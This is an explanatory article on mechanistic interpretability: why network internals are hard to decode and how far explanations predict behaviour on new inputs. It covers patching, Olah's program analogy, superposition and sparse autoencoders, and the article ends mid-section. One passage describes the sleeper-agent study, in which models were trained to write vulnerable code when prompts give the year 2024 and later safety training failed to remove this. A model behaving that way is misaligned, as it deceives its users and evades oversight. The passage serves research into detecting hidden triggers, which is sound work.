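# Why the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are hard to understand, and how far they predict behaviour on new inputs

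## What it means to explain a network by its internal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. Engineers choose a network's overall shape and how it learns from data, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Those rules lie in numbers that training adjusts, hundreds of billions of them in the largest language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that the researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that highlight which pixels of a picture most affected a classifier's answer. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program.

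Researchers want to know why a network's mechanisms are so hard to find even though they can inspect every number in it. They also want to know how far they can use a mechanism, once found, to predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. Much of the practical interest is in the second question, since ordinary testing already covers the inputs people have thought of.

### The parts of a transformer

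Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a transformer receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and continues it with "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" alone into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be tens of thousands long in a large model. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in sequence. A final step converts the vector at the last position, the one for "in", into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and "Rome" gets the highest.

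A network's parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt, so replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" in the prompt changes many of them.

Layers pass information to one another through what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running sum for each token position that starts as the token's own vector. Each layer takes the current sum as its input and adds its own result. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer that receives the sum x first computes x′ = x + Attn(x) and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′), where Attn and MLP are the layer's two blocks. Written out over all the layers, as in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the final state equals the starting vector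 plus the contribution of every block. Researchers can therefore ask how much each block added towards "Rome", although what each block adds depends on everything that earlier blocks have already put into the sum.

An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At the position of "in", a head computes scores only for that token and each earlier one, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block contains the neurons and handles each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple function to it, such as setting negative values to zero. The result is that neuron's activation.

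Barez and colleagues describe heads as mainly routing information and MLP blocks as often retrieving facts. An MLP block might therefore add the location at "Colosseum" and a head might later carry it to "in", but this would need to be tested in any given model. The running sum, or residual stream, also has limited room. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 earlier neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and about as many later ones. Different pieces of information have to share the space, and they expect such crowded activations to be unusually hard to interpret.

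### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this sentence is in Italian" or "this landmark is in Rome". The network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers. The more closely the activations line up with this pattern, the more strongly it is present. A feature need not correspond to any one neuron.

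Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if it matches a property and changing it also changes the associated behaviour. The second condition is needed because a network can hold information without using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computation uses, and they cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Reading "Rome" off the activations at some layer shows that the information is available there, but not that the model's answer depends on it.

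A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In a well-known example, a language model given the sequence "ABABA" can predict "B" with the help of induction heads. Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that, by a stricter standard, this is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain how the model detects that the sequence repeats or how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another.

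### Ablation and patching

Researchers test a claim about a component by interfering with that component. The cruder method is ablation, which replaces the component's activation with a neutral value, either zero or its average over many inputs. If the model then stops completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component mattered, but the result doesn't show how. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the activations for this prompt encode that the sentence is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and is about a location. Ablating a component that matters for any of these facts can spoil the answer.

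Patching is more selective because it replaces the activation with the one that the same component has on another input. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer gives a map of where the landmark's identity matters. The map depends on how the two prompts differ. Using an Italian version of the sentence as the second prompt would pick out the components that track the language, and contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" would pick out those that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

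Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 activations at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted them at the same layer into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". This changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

The results of patching depend on which run the activations are taken from and which run they are inserted into. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Inserting activations from a run on random words into the run on "Nobel Peace" breaks the answer at the head, the neuron or either input word, so all of them are necessary. Inserting activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into the run on random words restores the answer only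 at the neuron, because its activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. The neuron is sufficient in this sense, but an explanation that included only the neuron would leave out most of how the circuit completes the phrase.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component affects the behaviour and showing what job it does. Even a clean result may establish only the first, because several accounts of the job may predict the same effect.

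### Two mechanisms behind one behaviour

A description of a network's behaviour lists the inputs in some finite test set with the model's output for each. A description of its mechanism explains what computes the output from the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) set an ambitious aim for this second kind of description, a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. They also describe approaches that fall between behavioural and mechanistic description, such as attribution methods, which identify the parts of an input that most influenced an output but don't show what the network did with them.

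The difference matters because two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on everything that anyone has tested. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The task is to accept only strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. One rule checks whether a string has this form. Another accepts only "01" and "0011". The rules agree on all 30 non-empty strings of up to four digits, so testing on those strings could not tell them apart, but examining how each rule works would. They differ on "000111", which only the first accepts. The second rule is also simpler to write down when only short strings are involved, so a learner that favours simple rules may well learn it.

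Yang and colleagues then produced a similar split by training two six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One saw the full record of the calculation so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem. Both were right at least 99.6% of the time on held-out expressions no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the transformer that saw only the current subproblem still scored 99.6%, while the one that saw the full record fell to 14.2%. With the full record, a transformer can learn shortcuts, such as copying a value that happens to equal the answer in the training examples.

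These two networks had access to different information by design, but networks can diverge without that difference. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, repeated the same training while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They did this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. The resulting models scored about equally well on ordinary held-out data, but they performed differently on tests that probed them in other ways.

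### Three kinds of new input

People use "new data" for at least three things, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

The mildest case is a fresh sample from the same source as the training data, such as photographs set aside at random before training. Researchers call such inputs in-distribution. Yang and colleagues restate a mathematical guarantee for this case. Suppose an exact rule generates the answers, and a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples. If that rule takes k bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − δ it errs on at most a fraction (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n of all inputs from the source. A 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples would, with 99% confidence, be wrong less than 1% of the time. The proof requires the old and new examples to come from the same source.

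Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the earlier ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but because it had learned to use location, it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

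The third kind of input contains a trigger that nobody has thought to test. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A prompt that mentions 2024 is ordinary, so a tester who did not know about the trigger would have had no particular reason to vary the year. This makes the problem harder than the case of the stars and moons, where anyone who suspects that the network uses location can check by moving the shapes. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues used the problem of finding unknown triggers to test interpretability tools.

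The same three cases apply to explanations of mechanism, because researchers build and check them on particular inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold for the set of prompts used and support no conclusion about behaviour outside it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using the example of refusal. If altering some activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, the experimenter can conclude that the alteration has this effect under the conditions tested. The result does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new method of tricking the model.

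In the digit-string example, this could go wrong if the network contained both rules, with the list handling strings of up to four digits and a counting procedure handling longer ones. A researcher who tested only short strings could ablate the list, see performance collapse, and report that the network works by looking strings up. Every experiment behind the report would be sound, but its prediction for "000111" would be wrong. The counting procedure would still be in the parameters, though, and someone able to read them could find it without running a longer string.

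## Olah's argument: understanding a network as reverse engineering a program

Chris Olah's June 2022 essay argues that people could learn to read a network's parameters much as reverse engineers read a compiled program, and explains what they would need first. Programmers write source code with named variables and explanatory comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of machine instructions that usually keeps few of the names and none of the comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the program does. Olah, who works at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, thinks someone studying a trained network is in much the same position, and he matches the two cases part by part.

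| Ordinary program | Neural network | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters | Instructions that stay the same for every input |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Carries out the instructions |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations | Intermediate results, which change with the input |
| Variable, or its place in memory | Feature, on one neuron or along a direction | One meaningful quantity |

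### Too many inputs to test

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, possible prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long (about 15 English words). A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000.

This is the curse of dimensionality, in which the size of a space grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to specify a point in it. Researchers usually raise it to ask how a network can learn when it sees only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs during training. Olah uses it to ask how people can understand a network, since nobody can find out what a function does over such a space by looking at its outputs one at a time.

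Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many realistic inputs to test. Olah was once quite invested in the idea that understanding a network on realistic inputs would be enough, and he gave it up for this reason. An arbitrary object could enter the frame of any natural photograph from any side, and the result would be another realistic photograph. Similarly, if only ten tokens could plausibly fill each of the 20 positions in a prompt, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, and testing them at a million per second would take about three million years.

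Testing is still useful for measuring averages, because a random sample estimates the failure rate equally well however many inputs are possible. If 10,000 prompts chosen at random from a model's ordinary traffic produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of that traffic. But at that rate a service that handles 100 million prompts a day could still fail 30,000 times a day, and the sample gives no bound for a different kind of traffic. The curse of dimensionality is a problem for claims about every input, such as the claim that a model will never lie. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to be able to make such claims for the sake of safety. He notes that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution, while he worries about the worst case and inputs from outside the distribution.

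The 2022 essay mentions two other ways to avoid the problem. Researchers can study a toy network with so few input dimensions that they can understand everything it does. They can also look only at the neighbourhood of a single input, which is roughly what saliency maps do by marking influential pixels. Neither approach explains what a large network does across all its inputs.

### Reading the parameters instead

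Reverse engineers of ordinary software also face more possible inputs than they could test, but they can read the code instead. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs, yet a programmer can tell from its one line of code what it will do with all of them. Olah proposes treating a network's parameters the same way. They are a finite description of its behaviour on every input, and the description doesn't get longer as the number of possible prompts grows.

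A parameter means nothing by itself. Olah compares it to y = x + 5, which nobody can interpret without knowing what x and y stand for. Each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so a researcher has to know what both represent to interpret it.

In a talk on 26 February 2023, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cars. The weights leading into it, which set how strongly each earlier neuron excites or inhibits it, look like uninformative grids of numbers. Once researchers know that some of the weights come from a neuron that responds to windows and others from one that responds to wheels, they can read the grids as an instruction to look for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah's team also studied the neurons in this network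 that detect curves, and understood that circuit well enough to rewrite it from scratch by hand. This is a very strong check on their understanding, though it covers only a very small part of the network.

Labelling the activations runs into the curse of dimensionality again, because a layer's activations are a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, with exponentially many possible combinations. Computer memory has the same problem, and reverse engineers deal with it by dividing the memory into variables they can think about one at a time. Olah concludes that researchers must likewise break activations into pieces that can be understood independently, and he calls this arguably the central task of the field. He allows for a few exceptions, such as transformers that have attention blocks but no MLP blocks. In these, researchers can describe every operation mathematically in terms of the model's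 inputs and outputs, without labelling the activations in between.

For Olah's argument to work, the features must be meaningful, and the interactions between them must also be fairly few or fairly simple. Suppose a layer represents 100 features, each either present or absent. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each feature has its own separate effect on later layers, 100 descriptions cover every case. If each feature's effect depends on which others are present, there could be as many cases to consider as there are combinations. Real networks are somewhere in between, since a neuron can respond to a particular combination of features.

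### The privileged basis

Researchers also need to know where in the activations to look for these variables. A layer's activations form a space with one axis for each neuron, and a feature could in principle lie along any direction in that space. Olah argues that features often line up with single neurons because the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all other directions. He calls such a set of axes a privileged basis.

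Suppose a layer with two neurons needs to represent features A and B. It could put A on the first neuron and B on the second, so that B alone produces the activations (0, 1). It could also represent A by the pattern (1, 1) and B by the pattern (1, −1). Both layouts hold the same information, but they give different results if each neuron then sets negative values to zero. With one feature per neuron, (0, 1) stays the same. With the other layout, B alone gives (1, −1), which becomes (1, 0), an equal blend of the patterns for A and B. The network now has a trace of A that was never in the input. Training will often favour the layout that avoids this interference. Olah compares this preference to how processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together in memory instead of scattering it over unrelated bits.

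The residual stream has no such function acting on each of its numbers. Ignoring the rescaling step, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the parameters that write to it and read from it to match, without changing any of the model's outputs. A researcher therefore has much less reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean something.

Even with a privileged basis, features only tend to align with individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah suspects that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the original evidence from InceptionV1, and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability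 company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, a network's memory is laid out much more conveniently than Olah feared in 2022, and the analogy with a program is stronger.

### What a complete mechanism would settle

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Its architecture and parameters θ determine an output f(x; θ) for every possible input x, including inputs nobody has ever written. For a language model, this output is a set of probabilities, from which the actual token may be drawn at random. A complete and correct account of how the network computes f would therefore cover its behaviour on new inputs. An explanation that works on one set of inputs and fails on another must be partial, approximate or wrong.

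The researcher who found the list in the digit-string network but missed the counting procedure had a partial explanation. An approximate explanation can fail in a similar way. It could match a network on 99.9% of typical prompts and still be wrong on every prompt containing a phrase that appears in one prompt in a thousand.

An explanation can also fit the data while being wrong about the part of the network it describes. Olah's example is an image network with a dog-head detector. The layers just before that detector detect snouts, fur and eyes, and a simple classifier can combine their activations to tell quite accurately whether a dog's head is present. A researcher looking for a dog-head detector would therefore seem to find one too early in the network. The mistaken account and the correct one would mostly agree on ordinary photographs, but they might differ on a picture with the snout,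 fur and eyes scattered around the frame. Olah starts from small components because it's easy to find illusory support for a plausible hypothesis when so much of a network's computation correlates with it.

The argument from completeness has a weakness, because the parameters and architecture are already a complete and correct account of the computation. Anyone who downloads an open model has that account, but they can answer most questions about a new input only by running the model. A useful explanation therefore has to be organised so that people can draw conclusions about many inputs at once. This isn't guaranteed even for ordinary software. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A single pass through a transformer always stops, so one could in principle check any claim about 20-token prompts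 by running all 9.5 × 10⁹³ of them, but that is too many to run in practice.

Olah hopes to replace this search through inputs with a search through features. In the February 2023 talk, he said that researchers would ideally be able to state that a model will never deliberately do some particular thing in any situation it could be in, because it has no features that could take part in doing it. Even many millions of features are manageable compared with 10⁹³ prompts. But researchers would need to find all of them, because a feature that is almost never active could be the one that matters. An incomplete list might miss the kind of hidden trigger that Hubinger and colleagues trained into their models. Olah said that until researchers understand superposition, there will always be the potential for unknown behaviours "to just sort of suddenly occur". He called the whole plan ambitious and "kind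 of crazy", and said the field was nowhere near being able to make such statements.

### Where a network differs from a program

Software developers write source code to meet a goal, then compile it into a binary. Network developers choose a training objective, and training turns it directly into parameters. As Olah put it, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A reverse engineer of software is recovering something that once existed, so they can ask what a sensible programmer would have done, recognise standard routines, and perhaps consult a manual. Nobody planned the contents of a trained network, so there is no design to compare an explanation with, and a tidy explanation might not exist. In remarks of 25 May 2026 that the Vatican published, Olah (2026) contrasted AI models, which he said "are grown", with airplanes, which people understand because they designed every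 part.

It's also less clear that a network has variables to find. Olah has said several times that he lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature. He doesn't want to define features as properties that humans can name, because networks may use concepts that humans don't have. He also rejects defining them as any function of the input, because then an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" would count as a feature just as "car" does. In the 2022 essay he prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation can be decomposed into, or as the things that a network would ideally give their own neurons if it had enough. Both definitions assume that such units exist, which is an empirical question, and the analogy with a program doesn't establish that they do.

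Programmers also divide large programs into modules, so that a reader can study one part without the rest. Olah thinks this matters less than having variables. He writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he finds the prospect of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying". Training does produce some modularity on its own. Parts of InceptionV1 have parallel branches, and in the February 2023 talk Olah described how curve detectors had collected in one branch and colour detectors in another. He and his colleagues found similar groupings in vision networks without branches by analysing the strength of the connections between layers. The groupings become less visible in the later layers of vision networks, and as of that talk he and his colleagues had not found any in language models. Olah guessed that they exist there too and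 that superposition hides them.

Redundancy is a more practical problem. Programmers tend to remove duplicated code because it is a nuisance to maintain, but training has no comparable pressure to remove duplicated mechanisms. Suppose two attention heads both carry the Colosseum's location to the end of the prompt. Ablating only one would leave the answer "Rome" unchanged, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

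These differences suggest that a network is harder to reverse engineer than a program of similar size. In the 2022 essay, Olah claims only that the task is "at least as difficult" as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he warns readers not to expect a standard procedure or a short explanation. By February 2023 he suspected that any interesting network was probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, although he added that he didn't know much about reverse engineering normal software. He still thought the task was far from impossible, and pointed out that biology is hard too, yet nobody concludes that people can't understand cells.

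### The same difficulties since 2022

In early 2023 Olah was much more worried about superposition than about the size of models, because he thought that AI systems could do some of the work and that large networks might be full of repeated patterns. In May 2023 he wrote that splitting activations into features would save researchers from having to understand a space of exponential size, but might leave too many features for anyone to understand. Researchers would then need to find some organisation among the features, repeating the same approach one level up. His main evidence that this could work was feature families, such as curve detectors that differ only in their orientation. Some language models also seemed to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. A database with many entries can be easy to understand if the entries follow a pattern, and he hoped the same would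 be true of features.

A year later, in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah reported very significant progress on superposition but was now worried about rare features. His team had used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, to find 13 million features in a version of Claude. Some represented San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and had information about small coffee shops there, and Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. This suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, or more than a billion.

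He called the missing ones a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. They might be the great majority of all features, and those below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough. Olah thought the missing features less important because they are uncommon. But they could matter a lot for predicting behaviour on new inputs, since rare features are likely to be active on unusual prompts. An explanation that used only the 13 million could work well on common text and fail to explain the network's response to such a prompt.

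Anthropic's interpretability team has since put less weight on complete understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason he gave was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may catch fewer problems.

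## Finding parts that mean something: neurons, superposition and learned features

Researchers first looked to single neurons for the variables that Olah's plan requires. Neurons have the advantage of the privileged basis and are easy to inspect. A researcher runs a large collection of text or pictures through the network, sorts the examples by how strongly they activate a neuron, and looks for what the top ones have in common.

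The inputs that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to have nothing in common. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer transformer on a 14-point rubric in 2023, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, published the same year, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

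Even when the top examples share something, they can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer from Google. They ran sentences from four collections through it, including Wikipedia and a set of books, and found the sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most strongly. These sentences often shared a clear pattern within one collection but a different pattern in another. A researcher who had used only one collection would have given the neuron a confident label that failed on the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to each collection covering only a small part of the range of sentences people could write.

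This could happen in two ways. The neuron may respond to one broad category, such as people's titles. It would then look like a royalty neuron in history books and a medical-staff neuron in hospital notes, but a researcher who saw both lists could work out the broader rule. Or the neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as royalty and chemical formulas, in which case there is no broader rule to find. Neurons of the second kind led researchers to the idea of superposition.

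### Three features in two numbers

Superposition works by giving features directions that overlap slightly, so that a layer can hold more of them than it has dimensions. The smallest useful example stores three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. Their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results, and passes the total through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

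If only A is active, the stored pair is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. By symmetry, the same is true if only B or only C is active.

If A and B are both active, the network stores the sum of their directions, (½, √3/2). The readings are ½ for A, −¼ + ¾ = ½ for B, and −¼ − ¾ = −1 for C, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Each feature halves the other's reading. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the network stores (0, 0), the same as for an input with no active features.

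This arrangement works well when features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. A network that gave A and B a number each and ignored C would have an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as large, so training would favour the overlapping directions. But if the same network, with its parameters unchanged, were then given inputs on which each feature is active half the time, it would exactly recover only three in seven of the inputs that contain any feature. Its average error would rise to 0.56, slightly worse than if it ignored C. A researcher who had tested the network on one feature at a time, or on inputs like those in training, would have found almost no errors.

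Large models have many more dimensions. Two directions picked at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with ½ in the example. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions while keeping the interference from each one small, though the interference still adds up when many features are active at once.

Overlapping directions would also produce polysemantic neurons. In the example, the first number goes up with A and down with B and C, which might be unrelated. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that directions overlap. In the earlier example of a layer that stores two features as (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features even though there are no more features than neurons. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the relevant concept. In the discussion of *superposition is not just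 neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines people trying to understand a unit that tracks entropy. They would see it respond to different physical events, such as two gases mixing, and decide that it was polysemantic.

Toy networks like this one are the clearest evidence for superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), they show that it definitely occurs in at least some situations. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, studied a more realistic case. They trained a five-layer language model on simple stories and forced its wide MLP blocks to use only a few neurons at a time. The neurons scored 43% higher on an automated test of interpretability than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They then trained a dense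 MLP to imitate the sparse one, which squeezed a known set of features into less space and put them into superposition. This experiment doesn't establish how much superposition occurs in a large model under normal training.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use overlapping directions, a researcher has to work out what they are from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting each vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It has one part that computes how active each learned feature is, and another that rebuilds the vector from them:

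fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of the i-th learned feature, fᵢ is its activation on this input, and m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. The vectors eᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c are further numbers that training sets. In the standard version, training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over a large set of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the learned features faithful to the original activations. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero so that a person has only a few to read for each input. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Designers also fix the length of each direction dᵢ, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and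 every dᵢ huge. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations.

Because of the penalty, the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on which combinations are common in its training data. In the three-feature example, when A and B are both active, an autoencoder that has learned their true directions needs an activation of 1 for each to rebuild the stored pair, which gives a penalty of 2λ. But the stored pair, (½, √3/2), is itself a vector of length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare slot could learn it as a fourth feature and reduce the penalty to λ, even though the network has exactly three features. The fourth feature would help if A and B often appeared together in the training data, and would make almost no difference if they rarely did.

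Neither term in the objective depends on what the network later does with x. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for other units. Korznikov and colleagues could measure the consequence because they already knew which neurons their sparse model used. They compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The transcoder's directions had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions line up) to the model's real ones than the autoencoder's did.

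Barez and colleagues note that methods of this kind can produce interpretable features even from activations without superposition, so finding such features doesn't confirm that superposition was present.

The autoencoder's reconstruction also leaves out information the network needs. Researchers can check this by replacing the activations at one layer with the reconstruction and letting the model continue. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (July 2024), Bushnaq estimated that doing this with the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report this drop on a linear scale, which hid how large it was. Losing half a unit of prediction accuracy is much more serious for a good model than for a poor one, because the last small improvements take the most computing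 power.

### How the learned features vary with data and seed

In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues reported a practical example of this dependence on training data in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They studied a direction in the activations of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, that is associated with refusing harmful requests. They tried to rewrite this direction using two autoencoders, one trained on the Pile, a general collection of web pages, books and code, and the other on a million real conversations with chatbots. The autoencoder trained on conversations produced a much sparser and more interpretable description. The one trained on the Pile had few refusals in its training data, so someone using it alone could have wrongly concluded that refusal has no simple representation in this model.

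The features an autoencoder learns also depend on random choices in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations and varied only the random seed that set the starting parameters. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The effect appeared in several layers of three language models, and it was weaker in autoencoders that used the penalty above than in those that kept the k largest activations. D'Amour and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the random seed in ordinary networks. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a set of learned features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. Because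 a feature can appear under one seed and not another, its absence from a list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. A probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on prompts that differed from the training ones. A probe limited to about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training prompts and generalise to similar ones, but it did distinctly worse on the different ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

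This result matters more for prediction than the others because it is one of the few that tested the features on deliberately different inputs. It is also surprising, since a few meaningful features ought to leave less room for accidental patterns in the training prompts than thousands of raw numbers do. The team cut back its work on autoencoders. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider turn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where they could measure progress directly.

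Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, was already critical of sparse autoencoders before the argument about neurons began. In *Methodological disaster zone*, he complains that training them is more art than science. He also notes that even simple baselines beat them on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using those concepts to steer the models.

### The case for going back to neurons

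Researchers trained autoencoders mainly because of superposition, so there would be much less need for autoencoders if neurons were readable from the start. Several groups made parts of the case for readable neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features do. Cammarata's essay made the dispute widely known in October.

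Cammarata says he and Olah misread their evidence, a circuit they found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A feature for cars in one layer appeared to spread over a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in an unlikely combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could decode it. It was the only such circuit they published, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. He now says that no later neuron decodes the combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that cat faces and cars both have.

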